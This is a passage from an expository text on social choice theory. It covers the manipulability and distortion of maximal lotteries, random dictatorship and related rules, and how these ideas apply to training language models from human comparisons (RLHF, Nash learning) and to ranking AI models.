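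With these preferences, no single voter can gain by lying when the honest ballots produce a Condorcet winner, even if the lie creates a cycle. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker state this for all versions of maximal lotteries, and Hoang proves it for the unweighted one. A short argument covers the weighted version:

1. Let x be the Condorcet winner under honest ballots, so x beats every other option by at least 1. One changed ballot can shift a margin by at most 2.
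2. If the voter likes y less than x, the lie can at most make y beat x by 1.
3. If the voter likes y more than x, the honest ballot already ranks y above x, so the lie can't help y against x. Option y still loses to x by at least 1.
4. The lottery chosen after the lie is maximal for the new ballots, so its expected margin against x is not negative. It must therefore give the options the voter likes less than x at least as much total probability as those the voter likes more.

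In the original five-voter election, the lie changes the outcome from c for certain to an even lottery. For the lying voter, the alternative drawn is better than c with probability 1/3 and worse with probability 1/3. A voter with pairwise-comparison preferences therefore gains nothing by lying, but one who maximizes expected utility still might.

Hoang's proof covers any number of liars who share one true ranking, but not groups whose members have different rankings. An example with seven voters and four options shows that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners can prevent two voters from gaining by lying together, even with pairwise-comparison preferences. However, the unweighted version does prevent this if the voters' true preferences fit a line, without rejecting any ballots.

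How reassuring this is depends on whether people judge lotteries this way. Pairwise comparisons ignore how much better or worse an outcome is. A voter who ranks a, b, c, d would be indifferent between b for certain and a coin flip between a and d, even if a were barely better than b and d were catastrophic. Hoang argues that real voters may be more cautious and so have even less reason to give up a certain Condorcet winner for a gamble. That is plausible for voters who see the winner as a good compromise, but not for those who think it nearly as bad as their last choice. Pairwise-comparison preferences can also form cycles, with a voter preferring lottery p to q, q to r and r to p.

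In elections without a Condorcet winner, this defense fails too. The lie in the nine-voter election yields a dominating lottery, which a voter with pairwise-comparison preferences also prefers. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least four options and an odd number of at least five voters, every rule that always elects Condorcet winners sometimes gives voters with these preferences a reason to lie. With three options and an odd number of voters, the plain Condorcet rule never gives them a reason to lie, unlike maximal lotteries.

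Maximal lotteries do guarantee that a voter with pairwise-comparison preferences never prefers the lottery that would have resulted from staying at home. But voting doesn't always help, since one extra ballot may leave the Condorcet winner unchanged.

### How often does the rule randomize?

With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, a maximal lottery uses chance only if there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated 100,000 elections for each number of voters and options, treating all combinations of ballots as equally likely and ignoring who cast each ballot. With 501 voters, the weighted version gave the following results.

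| Number of options | One certain winner | Lottery over three options | Lottery over five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |

With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, a maximal lottery always includes an odd number of options, so none includes two or four. Even with 21 options available, the lotteries included only 2.87 on average. In an electorate of this size, random dictatorship would nearly always spread the probability over all the options.

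These figures probably overstate how much the rule randomizes in practice, because this way of generating ballots is known to produce too few Condorcet winners. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences come from a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of elections with three options and 59% of those with 50.

The simulations also tested every possible false ballot for each type of voter, in smaller electorates with three to six options. As the number of voters grew, the share of elections in which someone could obtain a dominating lottery by lying approached the share with no Condorcet winner, which is about a quarter with five options. The unweighted version was much harder to manipulate, because a single voter can rarely reverse a majority in a large electorate.

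A voter who maximizes expected utility may still have reason to lie in some of the remaining elections, as the five-voter example shows. But the lie would have to create a cycle, which is possible only if the Condorcet winner has a very narrow lead over some rival. In a large electorate with a clear winner, a single voter cannot exploit the rule.

### Training a language model to play the game

A language model already draws its answers at random, so a lottery over answers is natural for it to learn. The usual way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict these comparisons by giving each answer a score, called a reward, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high rewards. Since the rewards put all the answers in a single order, they can't represent a cycle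 of preferences.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. Training then becomes a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the estimated probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model could do better by changing how it answers. The payoff also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much a model's answer probabilities differ from the reference model's.

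The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the equilibrium is the maximal lottery of the people's comparisons when there is one prompt, a finite list of answers and no penalty. If the nine voters were comparing three answers, the trained model would give answer b five times out of nine.

The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Build an opponent by blending the current model with the reference model. The blend is geometric, so an answer is likely only if neither model considers it very unlikely.
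2. Estimate how often each answer would beat the opponent's answers.
3. Starting from the blend, raise the probability of answers that win often and lower the probability of those that lose.

The repeated blending keeps the model near the reference and steadies training. When preferences form a cycle, a model that only learned to beat its latest version might keep moving from a to c to b and back to a. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with a table of answer probabilities, the latest version approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, so there is no need to store and average all the earlier versions.

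A real language model has too many possible answers to list in a table. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) outlines a practical version. This version samples one answer from the current model and one from the blend of the current and reference models, then adjusts the current model to make it more likely to win. One setting controls the blend. At 0 the model plays against itself, and at 1 it plays only against the reference model.

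*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested a related method on a population with cyclic preferences over three colors. The trained language model named each color about 33% of the time, as the maximal lottery requires.

The guarantee about clones is weaker for texts than for a short list of candidates, because two similar answers are rarely next to each other on everyone's ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that even extremely close approximations to clones can change the lottery. For example, suppose 51 of 101 people prefer answer a to answer b, so a wins for certain. Then a revised version of a is added, which 90 people prefer to the original. Everyone ranks the two versions next to each other except one person, who ranks b below the original and above the revision. The original still beats b by 1 vote, but b beats the revision by 1, and the revision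 beats the original by 79. The maximal lottery now gives b a probability of 79/81 and each version of a only 1/81.

### What Nash learning guarantees on average

People who disagree about answers also differ in how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well a model trained only on comparisons can serve its users on average. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A user with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x in a comparison with probability

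1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how precisely choices follow utilities. With β = 10, a user who values x at 0.1 more than y chooses x 73% of the time. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case. A model is permitted if it is within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

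For Nash learning, the distortion is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about β/2 unless β is small. With β = 10, users on average get at least a fifth of the best achievable utility, however their utilities differ and whichever answers they happened to compare.

The proof first bounds the chance that x wins a comparison by a linear expression. Write U(x) for the average utility of x over all users. Each unit of U(x) raises the chance that x beats y by at most β/4, the steepest slope of the choice curve. Each unit of U(y) lowers it by at least s, where s is how far above 1/2 a user's probability of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 lies. This gives

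(chance that x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(x) − s · U(y)

The equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted opponent, including the one that is best for users on average, so the left side is at least zero when x comes from the equilibrium model and y from the best one. The best model's average utility is therefore at most β/(4s) times the equilibrium model's, and β/(4s) equals the formula above.

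No method can guarantee less distortion if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers. Suppose a small minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount. If the minority is the right size, every answer wins half of its comparisons with every other, so no method can tell from the data which one is special. But the special answer's average utility is higher than the others' by the same factor as in the formula.

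The guarantee gets worse as choices become more precise because the noise in users' choices shows how strong their preferences are. A user who barely cares chooses almost at random, while one who cares a lot chooses consistently. With a very high β, even a tiny preference produces a consistent choice, so the comparisons reveal only the rankings.

For RLHF, the worst case is at least about β, twice as bad, even if the model may move as far from the reference as it likes. In that case the distortion is also at most about β²/4. With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers:

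| Users | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 1/β | 0 | 1 |
| A tiny minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 10 and a minority of 2 in 10,000 users, a has an average utility of about 0.1 and b of 0.0002. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because the minority reliably chooses it. If almost all the comparisons involve c, the rewards depend mainly on these rare wins, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference model also almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents the trained model from producing it much more often, RLHF shifts nearly all the probability from a to b, whose average utility is about 500 times lower. With Nash learning, the loss would be at most fivefold.

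This example is extreme because, with the numbers above, c would have to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b, even though the reference model hardly ever produces it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, which is closer to common practice. The twofold gap without a KL limit doesn't depend on a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model, but it is much smaller. When utilities are modeled as distances, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) cites a distortion of 3 for maximal lotteries.

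### Ranking AI models

Public leaderboards also have to combine comparisons from people who want different things. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site then fits one quality score per model to these choices, using the same statistical method as the reward step of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The ranking also depends on which pairs of models users see, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

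*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposed maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents, partly because of how they treat clones. If a developer enters a second copy of a model with identical results, the two copies share the original's probability. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the rule to human comparisons of language models. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the probability. Otherwise the lottery divides the probability among several models, without ranking them, so that no single rival beats the mix overall.

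In the paper's data, the English-language comparisons have a Condorcet winner, while the Spanish-language ones lead to a mixture of models, so the lottery can depend heavily on who votes. Even a small change in the mix of users can shift it without reversing any majority, much as one changed ballot cut a's probability from 1/3 to 1/7 in the nine-voter election. The paper proposes a robust version, which chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible user populations. This reduces the evaluation's dependence on one sample of users, but the chosen lottery may not suit any single population especially well.

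All these training and evaluation guarantees assume that people compare answers honestly. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, choices are noisy but depend only on the user's own utilities, not on what the user hopes to achieve by answering. A labeler who knew how others had voted could profit by reporting that their second-best answer was better than their best, the same swap that could benefit the voter who ranked b, c, a.

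## What honesty costs in welfare

A rule that uses only rankings cannot account for how strongly voters prefer one option to another, so it will sometimes pick an option that leaves voters much worse off in total than another would have. Distortion measures how bad this can get. If voters have utilities, distortion is the total utility of the best option divided by the expected total utility of the rule's choice. If they have costs, it is the expected total cost of the rule's choice divided by the total cost of the best option. Both ratios are for the worst case across all possible ballots and all utilities or costs consistent with them. A rule that always picked the best option would have a distortion of 1.

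Comparing the lowest distortion of any strategyproof rule with the lowest of any rule shows how much welfare we lose by requiring honesty. The loss depends heavily on how the model measures welfare, and there are two main models.

### Voters and options as points

In the metric model, voters and options are points in some space, and the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The voting rule can use the voters' rankings but not the positions.

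The five-voter election can be placed on a line, with option a at 0, c at 1 and b at 2. The voter who ranks c first stands at c. The other four could stand in different places and still submit the same ballots, since a voter at equal distances from two options may rank them either way.

| Position of the other four voters | Total cost of a or b | Total cost of c | Expected cost under random dictatorship | Ratio to the best |
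|---|---|---|---|---|
| At their favorite | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Halfway between their favorite and c | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

An even simpler election limits what any rule can achieve. Two voters disagree about two options, a and b, which are 2 apart. If the voter who prefers a stands at a and the other stands halfway between the options, the voters' total distance is 1 to a and 3 to b. If the voter who prefers b stands at b and the other stands halfway, the totals are reversed. The votes are the same in both cases, so a rule without chance may pick the option with three times the total distance, and its distortion is at least 3. A coin flip gives an average total of 2 in both cases, and any other odds give a higher average in one of them, so no randomized rule has a distortion below 2.

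The Copeland rule, which elects the option with the most head-to-head wins, has a distortion of 5. Finding a deterministic rule with a distortion of 3 took several years, until *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) presented one.

### Random dictatorship costs at most 3 − 2/n times the optimum

Random dictatorship does slightly better than 3, as Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved. In their worst case, x and y are 2 apart, n − 1 voters stand at x, and one voter stands halfway and votes for y. Option x costs only that voter anything, so its total cost is 1. Option y costs 2(n − 1) + 1 = 2n − 1. The draw elects y with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is

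(n − 1)/n · 1 + 1/n · (2n − 1) = 3 − 2/n

With 100 voters, this is 2.98.

A short argument shows that the ratio is never higher. Let x be the best option, and write d for distance. Suppose the draw selects voter i, whose favorite is y. Then y is at least as close to i as x is. Any other voter j can reach y by way of x and i, so

d(j, y) ≤ d(j, x) + d(x, i) + d(i, y) ≤ d(j, x) + 2d(i, x)

Adding this up over all the other voters, and using d(i, y) ≤ d(i, x) for voter i, gives

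cost of y ≤ cost of x + 2(n − 1) · d(i, x)

Each voter is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected value of d(i, x) is the cost of x divided by n. The expected cost is therefore at most 1 + 2(n − 1)/n = 3 − 2/n times the cost of x.

The same argument works when voters have unequal chances of being picked. If w is the largest chance any voter has, the expected cost is at most 1 + 2(n − 1)w times the optimum. The example above reaches this bound when that voter is the one placed halfway. Since w is at least 1/n, equal chances give the lowest distortion. A fixed dictator has w = 1 and a distortion of 2n − 1, or 199 with 100 voters.

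The same ratio can arise without a lone dissenter. Suppose each voter has a different favorite at distance 1, everyone else's favorites are at distance 3, and a compromise is at distance 1 from everybody. The total distance from the voters is n for the compromise and 1 + 3(n − 1) for each favorite, so the ratio is again 3 − 2/n.

Both examples depend on voters who like the best option almost as much as their favorite. Anshelevich and Postl call voters α-decisive if the distance to their favorite is at most α times the distance to their second choice, and show that the distortion is then at most 2 + α − 2/n. If a committee elects one of its own members and each member's ideal candidate is themselves, α is 0 and the distortion is below 2.

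### No strategyproof rule does better

With three or more options, no strategyproof rule has a lower metric distortion than uniform random dictatorship. The proof combines a simple observation with Gibbard's theorem:

1. Suppose a rule is not unanimous, so that on some ballots everyone ranks x first but another option has a positive probability. Put all the voters at x and all the other options at distance 1. The positions fit the ballots, x costs nothing, and the rule's expected cost is positive. The distortion is therefore infinite.
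2. A rule with finite distortion must then be unanimous, and a strategyproof, unanimous rule for three or more options is a random dictatorship.
3. Every random dictatorship has a distortion of at least 3 − 2/n, and only equal chances achieve it.

*The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* (2021) also uses the link between finite distortion and unanimity, in a model that divides voters into districts. Gibbard's theorem applies here because the metric model doesn't restrict a single voter's utilities. For any utilities, we can choose distances to the options that fall in proportion to the rise in utility.

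The argument applies only when there are at least three options. With two, a rule can elect each option with probability proportional to the square of its vote count. Anshelevich and Postl show that this lottery has a distortion of 2, the best possible. It is also strategyproof, since an extra vote for an option never lowers its chances. In the lone-dissenter example with 100 voters, it elects y with probability 1 in 9,802 instead of 1 in 100.

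*Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) states in a single line that no truthful randomized rule can have distortion below 3. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) proves a general lower limit of 3 only for truthful rules that use just first choices. For truthful rules that use full rankings, it proves a lower limit of 7/3, using three options at the corners of a triangle. This limit is lower because the rules can use the options' locations and only need to deter lies by voters whose costs are their distances to those locations. Gibbard's theorem does not apply to this easier task.

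Such knowledge can eliminate the welfare loss from requiring honesty. If the options lie on a line in a known order, Feldman and colleagues' "spike" rule arranges the votes in that order and draws one at random, favoring positions near the middle. In the five-voter election, the five positions have probabilities 1/8, 5/24, 1/3, 5/24 and 1/8, so a, c and b each win with probability 1/3. The expected cost in the second row of the table falls from 4.4 to 4, twice the optimum. The rule is truthful for voters who prefer closer options, and its distortion is 2, the lowest possible on a line for any rule that uses only rankings, even if everyone is sure to be honest.

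### What rules can achieve if voters are honest anyway

Rules that don't have to be strategyproof can achieve lower distortion, but researchers needed years to prove it. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) lists classes of rules whose distortion can't go below 3, including rules that use only the head-to-head counts, such as maximal lotteries, and rules that always elect somebody's first choice.

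| Year | Result for randomized rules | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n |
| 2023 | Maximal lotteries mixed with a refined random dictatorship | 2.753 |
| August 2026 | Maximal lotteries mixed equally with Integrated Veto | 2.5 |
| August 2026 | Stable lotteries with a random number of draws | 2.1441 |
| September 2026 | Generalized stable lotteries | 2.1248 |
| 2021 | Lower limit for every rule | 2.1126 |

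*Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2021) proved the lower limit, disproving a conjecture that some rule achieves a distortion of 2. In a large electorate, the best strategyproof guarantee is therefore about 41% higher than the best known guarantee without strategyproofness. With only two voters there is no gap, because random dictatorship achieves 2.

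The first two improvements mix rules that do badly in different elections. Suppose 49 of 100 voters stand at x, and 51 stand halfway between x and y and vote for y. Option y is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery elects it, although the voters' total distance to y is 149/51 = 2.92 times their total distance to x. Under random dictatorship, the ratio is only 1.98 on average. If 99 voters stand at x and only one stands halfway and votes for y, the maximal lottery elects x and random dictatorship does badly. Charikar and colleagues found that the ratio for maximal lotteries comes close to 3 only when nearly half of the voters cluster tightly around the best option. They combined maximal lotteries with a rule that draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favorite among the options that pass a test based on head-to-head votes.

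*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) mixes maximal lotteries with a different rule, Integrated Veto, and Ye found the same mixture independently. Under Integrated Veto, each option starts with a score equal to its share of first choices. Each voter then continuously lowers the score of their least favorite option among those still above zero, all at the same rate, until every score is zero. An option's probability is proportional to its average score over the whole process. In the five-voter election, b reaches zero first, then a, then c, and the lottery is roughly 39% a, 27% b and 35% c. Mixing it equally with the maximal lottery, which elects c for certain, gives c a probability of about 67%.

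Frank's proof shows why an equal mix of Integrated Veto and a maximal lottery has a better distortion bound than the proof gives for either rule alone. For each member of a set of options, some share of voters fail to rank it above everything outside the set. Let q be the smallest such share. Let the lottery's loss be the probability it gives to options outside the set, with each option weighted by the share of voters who prefer the whole set to it. If the loss is at most λq for every set, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ. Integrated Veto has a loss of at most q², and a maximal lottery has a loss of at most q or 1/2, whichever is smaller. Either bound alone gives only λ = 1 and a distortion of at most 3. But the first bound is nearly as large as q only when q is near 1, and the second equals q only when q is 1/2 or less. Their average is never above 3q/4, so the mix has a distortion of at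 most 2.5.

Stable lotteries replace the mixture with a single game that extends the one behind maximal lotteries to several draws. A defender draws k options independently from a lottery, a challenger names another option, and a random voter picks a favorite from the k + 1. With the defender's best lottery, called a stable k-lottery, no challenger wins with probability above 1/(k + 1). The voting rule then draws once from this lottery.

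For k = 2, the five-voter election has the stable lottery 28% a, 20% b and 52% c. Electing c for certain would not be stable, because the two voters who rank a first would make a win 2/5 of the time, more than the permitted 1/3. If a random voter picks their favorite from three independent draws from a stable lottery, the pick follows the same lottery. For example, the two voters who rank b first pick it whenever it is drawn, with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The three who rank it last pick it only if all three draws are b, with probability 0.008. The average over the five voters is 0.2, the probability of b.

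*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* proves that stable lotteries with k = 2 or k = 3 have a distortion of 7/3. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, randomizes the number of draws, choosing among 1, 2, 9 and 10. If a voter prefers the challenger to a fraction r of the lottery, the voter prefers it to all k draws with probability rᵏ. The rule that reaches 2.1248 replaces rᵏ with another increasing function of r, chosen to minimize the distortion. No choice of this function gets below 2.1232, so closing the gap to the lower limit of 2.1126 would require another kind of rule or a proof of a higher limit. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra supplied the main ideas for the analysis. Shah also obtained the proofs for the random number of draws with GPT-5.6 Sol.

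### Utilities that add up to one

The second model gives voters utilities instead of distances. Multiplying one voter's utilities by a thousand leaves that voter's ballot unchanged, so the rule cannot give more weight to voters with stronger preferences. The usual solution is to assume that each voter's utilities are zero or more and add up to 1.

Random dictatorship does badly here. Suppose 10,000 voters choose among 301 options, one of which is x.

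- The first 1,000 voters split evenly over 100 favorites, so each favorite has ten supporters. They all rank x second, and they value their favorite and x at 1/2 each.
- The other 9,000 split evenly over another 100 favorites, with 90 supporters each. They all rank the remaining 100 options next, and they value these and their favorite at 1/101 each.

Option x has a total utility of 500. If random dictatorship draws one of the first 1,000 voters, the winner is worth 1/2 to ten people, a total of 5. Otherwise the winner is worth 1/101 to 90 people, a total of about 0.9. The expected total is about 1.3, and x's total is 384 times that. Choosing an option uniformly at random would give an expected total of 10,000/301, or about 33, and x's total is only 15 times that.

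Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, report that random dictatorship's distortion grows like m√m, where m is the number of options. Choosing an option uniformly at random has a distortion of only m. This is because, with n voters whose utilities each sum to 1, the average option has a total utility of n/m and the best one has at most n.

A strategyproof rule can do much better than both. The harmonic rule gives an option 1/k points for each ballot that ranks it in place k. With probability 1/2 the rule draws an option from the hat, and otherwise it elects an option with probability proportional to its points. This is a point voting rule in Barberà's sense, with the score for place k equal to

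(1/2n) · (1/m + 1/(kH)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

The scores fall from each place to the next and add up to 1/n, so the rule is strategyproof.

To see why it works, let W be the total utility of the best option x. A voter who ranks x in place k values it at no more than 1/k, because the k options down to x are each worth at least as much as x and together worth at most 1. So x has at least W points out of nH, and the harmonic half of the rule has an expected total utility of at least W²/(nH). The hat's half has n/m. The distortion is therefore at most

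2 / (W/(nH) + n/(mW)) ≤ √(mH)

With 100 options this is about 23, compared with 100 for the hat. The ballots help find x when W is large, and a random option is not much worse than x when W is small.

H grows like the logarithm of m, so the distortion grows like √(m log m). Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, credit Bhaskar and colleagues with proving that no strategyproof rule's distortion grows more slowly. Ebadian and colleagues' stable lottery rule is not strategyproof, and its distortion grows like √m, the best possible rate. The rule builds its lottery from small committees chosen so that as many voters as possible rank some member highly. In this model, requiring strategyproofness therefore multiplies the best achievable distortion only by a factor of order √(log m).

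| Rule | Strategyproof | Metric distortion | Distortion when utilities add up to 1 (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | yes | 3 − 2/n | m√m |
| Drawing an option from a hat | yes | infinite | m |
| Harmonic rule | yes | infinite | √(m log m) |
| Best rule without chance | no | 3 | m² |
| Best randomized rule | no | 2.1126 to 2.1248 | √m |

The two models can have different best rules, but Gkatzelis and colleagues found a modified harmonic rule that has bounded metric distortion and comes within a logarithmic factor of √m in the other model. No strategyproof rule with three or more options can do both, because finite metric distortion requires a random dictatorship, and even the uniform random dictatorship has distortion that grows like m√m in the other model. A designer who insists on honesty therefore has to decide which model fits the decision.

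The harmonic rule also achieves its low distortion in an odd way, by giving the ballots little influence. In the five-voter election, it elects a with probability 33.9% and b and c with probability 33.0% each. With 100 options, a unanimous favorite wins only about 10% of the time. Distortion can still be low because voters who rank the same option first might be nearly indifferent among all 100, but few groups would accept a rule that usually rejects an option everyone ranks first.

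Strategyproof rules fall further short of the best rule when the goal is fairness. Ebadian and colleagues compare a lottery with an alternative by dividing each voter's utility for the alternative by their expected utility from the lottery, then averaging these ratios over all voters. If the lottery neglects a group of voters, an alternative they like will have a high average, so a lottery is fair if no alternative does. Rescaling a voter's utilities does not change the ratios, so this measure does not require the assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1. With m alternatives, the best rule keeps every average to order log m for all utilities that fit the ballots, while no strategyproof rule can guarantee better than order √m.

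### Truthful substitutes for range voting

In range voting, voters score each option from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins. If voters score honestly and use the whole scale, the winner is always the option with the most total utility, but voters can gain by exaggerating. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen asked how close a truthful rule can come to that maximum utility. They prove that no truthful rule can guarantee more than 94% of it, even if the rule collects scores.

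For m options and many voters, random dictatorship and the hat each guarantee a share of order 1/m, while the random-pair rule guarantees only order 1/m². Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on this with a rule that guarantees 0.37/m^(3/4). It draws from the hat with probability 3/4, and otherwise draws a voter and then one of that voter's top √m options. They also show that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than order 1/m^(2/3). Lee matched this limit in 2019 with a similar rule that chooses between the two draws with equal probability and uses the voter's top m^(1/3) options.

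Ebadian and colleagues' stable lottery rule, which is not strategyproof, guarantees a share of order 1/√m on this scale too. Requiring strategyproofness therefore lowers the guarantee by a factor of order m^(1/6), which is about 2 for 100 options and 3 for 1,000, ignoring constants. The loss is larger than when utilities add up to 1, because a voter can now value many options highly and so count for more in the total than a voter who likes only one.

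### From worst cases to ordinary elections

The two rows of the first table have identical ballots, but under random dictatorship the expected total distance between the voters and the winner is 20% above the best option's in one row and 120% above it in the other. With five voters, it is guaranteed to be at most 2.6 times the best option's. Distortion is only this upper limit and doesn't measure how often voters' positions produce such poor results. Two rules can also reach their limits in different elections, as maximal lotteries and random dictatorship do, so a rule with lower distortion is not necessarily better in most elections.

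The comparison also favors the other rules because a distortion of 2.1248 assumes honest rankings. If voters lie, the rule still chooses well for the preferences on the ballots, but those differ from the voters' own. Depending on how much people lie, the true gap between random dictatorship and its competitors could be smaller than 41%, or random dictatorship could even do better.

Voters' honest mistakes can make random dictatorship perform worse than rules based on head-to-head votes. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) assumes that voters rank options partly at random, with closer options more likely to come first. In one version, an option's chance of being ranked first is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the voter. Suppose all voters stand at the same place, with one good option at distance 1 and 100 bad ones at distance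 10. Each bad option is 100 times less likely to come first than the good one, but because there are 100 of them, about half of the voters put a bad option first. Under random dictatorship, the winner's expected distance from the voters is then about (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, which is 5.5 times the optimum. A rule based on head-to-head votes would almost surely elect the good option, which beats each bad one on about 100 ballots out of 101.

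In large elections of this kind, Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that the Copeland rule has a distortion of at most 2, while random dictatorship's grows at least as fast as √m. When voters make no mistakes, random dictatorship does better, with a distortion of 3 compared with Copeland's 5. This is a strong argument against random dictatorship when voters face a long list of options that they barely know. It matters less when the list is short and voters have studied it, because they are then unlikely to name a bad option as their favorite by accident.

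Averages also hide risk. In the lone-dissenter example with 100 voters, random dictatorship usually elects the best option, but has a 1 in 100 chance of electing one whose total distance from the voters is 199 times as large. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) describes a stricter measure by Fain and colleagues, which averages the square of this ratio and so gives more weight to rare but very bad results. By this measure, random dictatorship's worst case grows in proportion to the number of voters. Under Fain and colleagues' "random referee" rule, which draws two voters to name their favorites and a third to choose between them, the worst case stays below a fixed limit. The third voter has no reason to lie, but the first two may do better by naming a second choice that the referee is more likely to accept.

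## Training an AI by following a randomly drawn person

RLHF trains a language model on comparisons from many people, who may disagree about politics, tone or how cautious an answer should be. Anyone who cares how the model behaves may have a reason to give false comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions labelers who might misreport to strengthen a bias or promote a narrative they favor. A user who rates answers about their own political party might do this, though a contractor paid per comparison probably wouldn't.

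### How a false comparison can pay

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with three answers.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | a | b | c |
| 45% | b | a | c |
| 25% | c | a | b |

If people compare every pair of answers equally often, RLHF learns rewards that rank the answers by Borda score. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can therefore end up using Borda's rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Here the average scores per person are 1.3 for a, 1.2 for b and 0.5 for c, so a model that maximizes the reward always gives answer a.

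Now suppose the 45% who like b best lie and rank its strongest rival, a, below c. The score of a falls to 0.85, the score of c rises to 0.95, and b wins with an unchanged 1.2.

This lie takes a large group, but a single labeler can manipulate methods that estimate how strongly each person feels. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that an answer's value to a labeler is linear in its features, so each feature's amount is multiplied by a fixed weight and the results are added. In their example, with the features named humor and detail here, answer a has 1/2 unit of each, and answer b has 3/4 unit of humor and no detail. The first labeler cares only about humor and the second only about detail, each with weight 1. A method that maximizes total value picks a, which is worth 1/2 to each labeler, over b, which is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. If the first labeler pretends to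 dislike detail as much as they like humor, a appears to be worth nothing to them. The apparent totals are then 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method picks b, which the first labeler prefers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that recent methods designed for people with diverse preferences are also open to manipulation. One of them maximizes the value to whoever gets the least. Suppose the second labeler gives both features weight 1/2. If both labelers are honest, this method picks *a*, which is worth 1/2 to each. If the first labeler tells the same lie as before, *a* appears worthless to them, and the method switches to *b*.

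One lying labeler can make the group lose almost all the value it could have had. Suppose ten labelers each value answer a at 0.1 and answer b at 0, while an eleventh values b at 0.01 and a at 0. Answer b also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care about that feature intensely, b's apparent total can rise just above a's total of 1. The method then picks b, whose true total is only 0.01, so the group loses 99% of the possible value.

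### What a strategyproof learner gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total value. Their bad case resembles the earlier election with 1,000 voters and a shared second choice. If each labeler values their favorite at 1 and the shared second choice at almost 1, the second choice has a total value of nearly k, while each favorite has a total of about 1.

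For randomized methods, the proof assumes that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules. But Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral rules, such as a coin toss between a random labeler's top two answers, which picks the compromise half the time in this example. The bound still holds for rules based on rankings, but proving it requires an example like Procaccia's bad elections, in which each labeler likes many answers almost equally but the others like only one of those answers. Hylland's theorem leads to the same bound for unanimous methods that also use the strength of preferences.

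Uniform random dictatorship reaches the bound if no answer has negative value for anyone. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favorite answer, which is worth at least as much to them as the compromise. So no strategyproof method can offer a better guarantee of this kind unless there are limits on what people may want or what the model can do.

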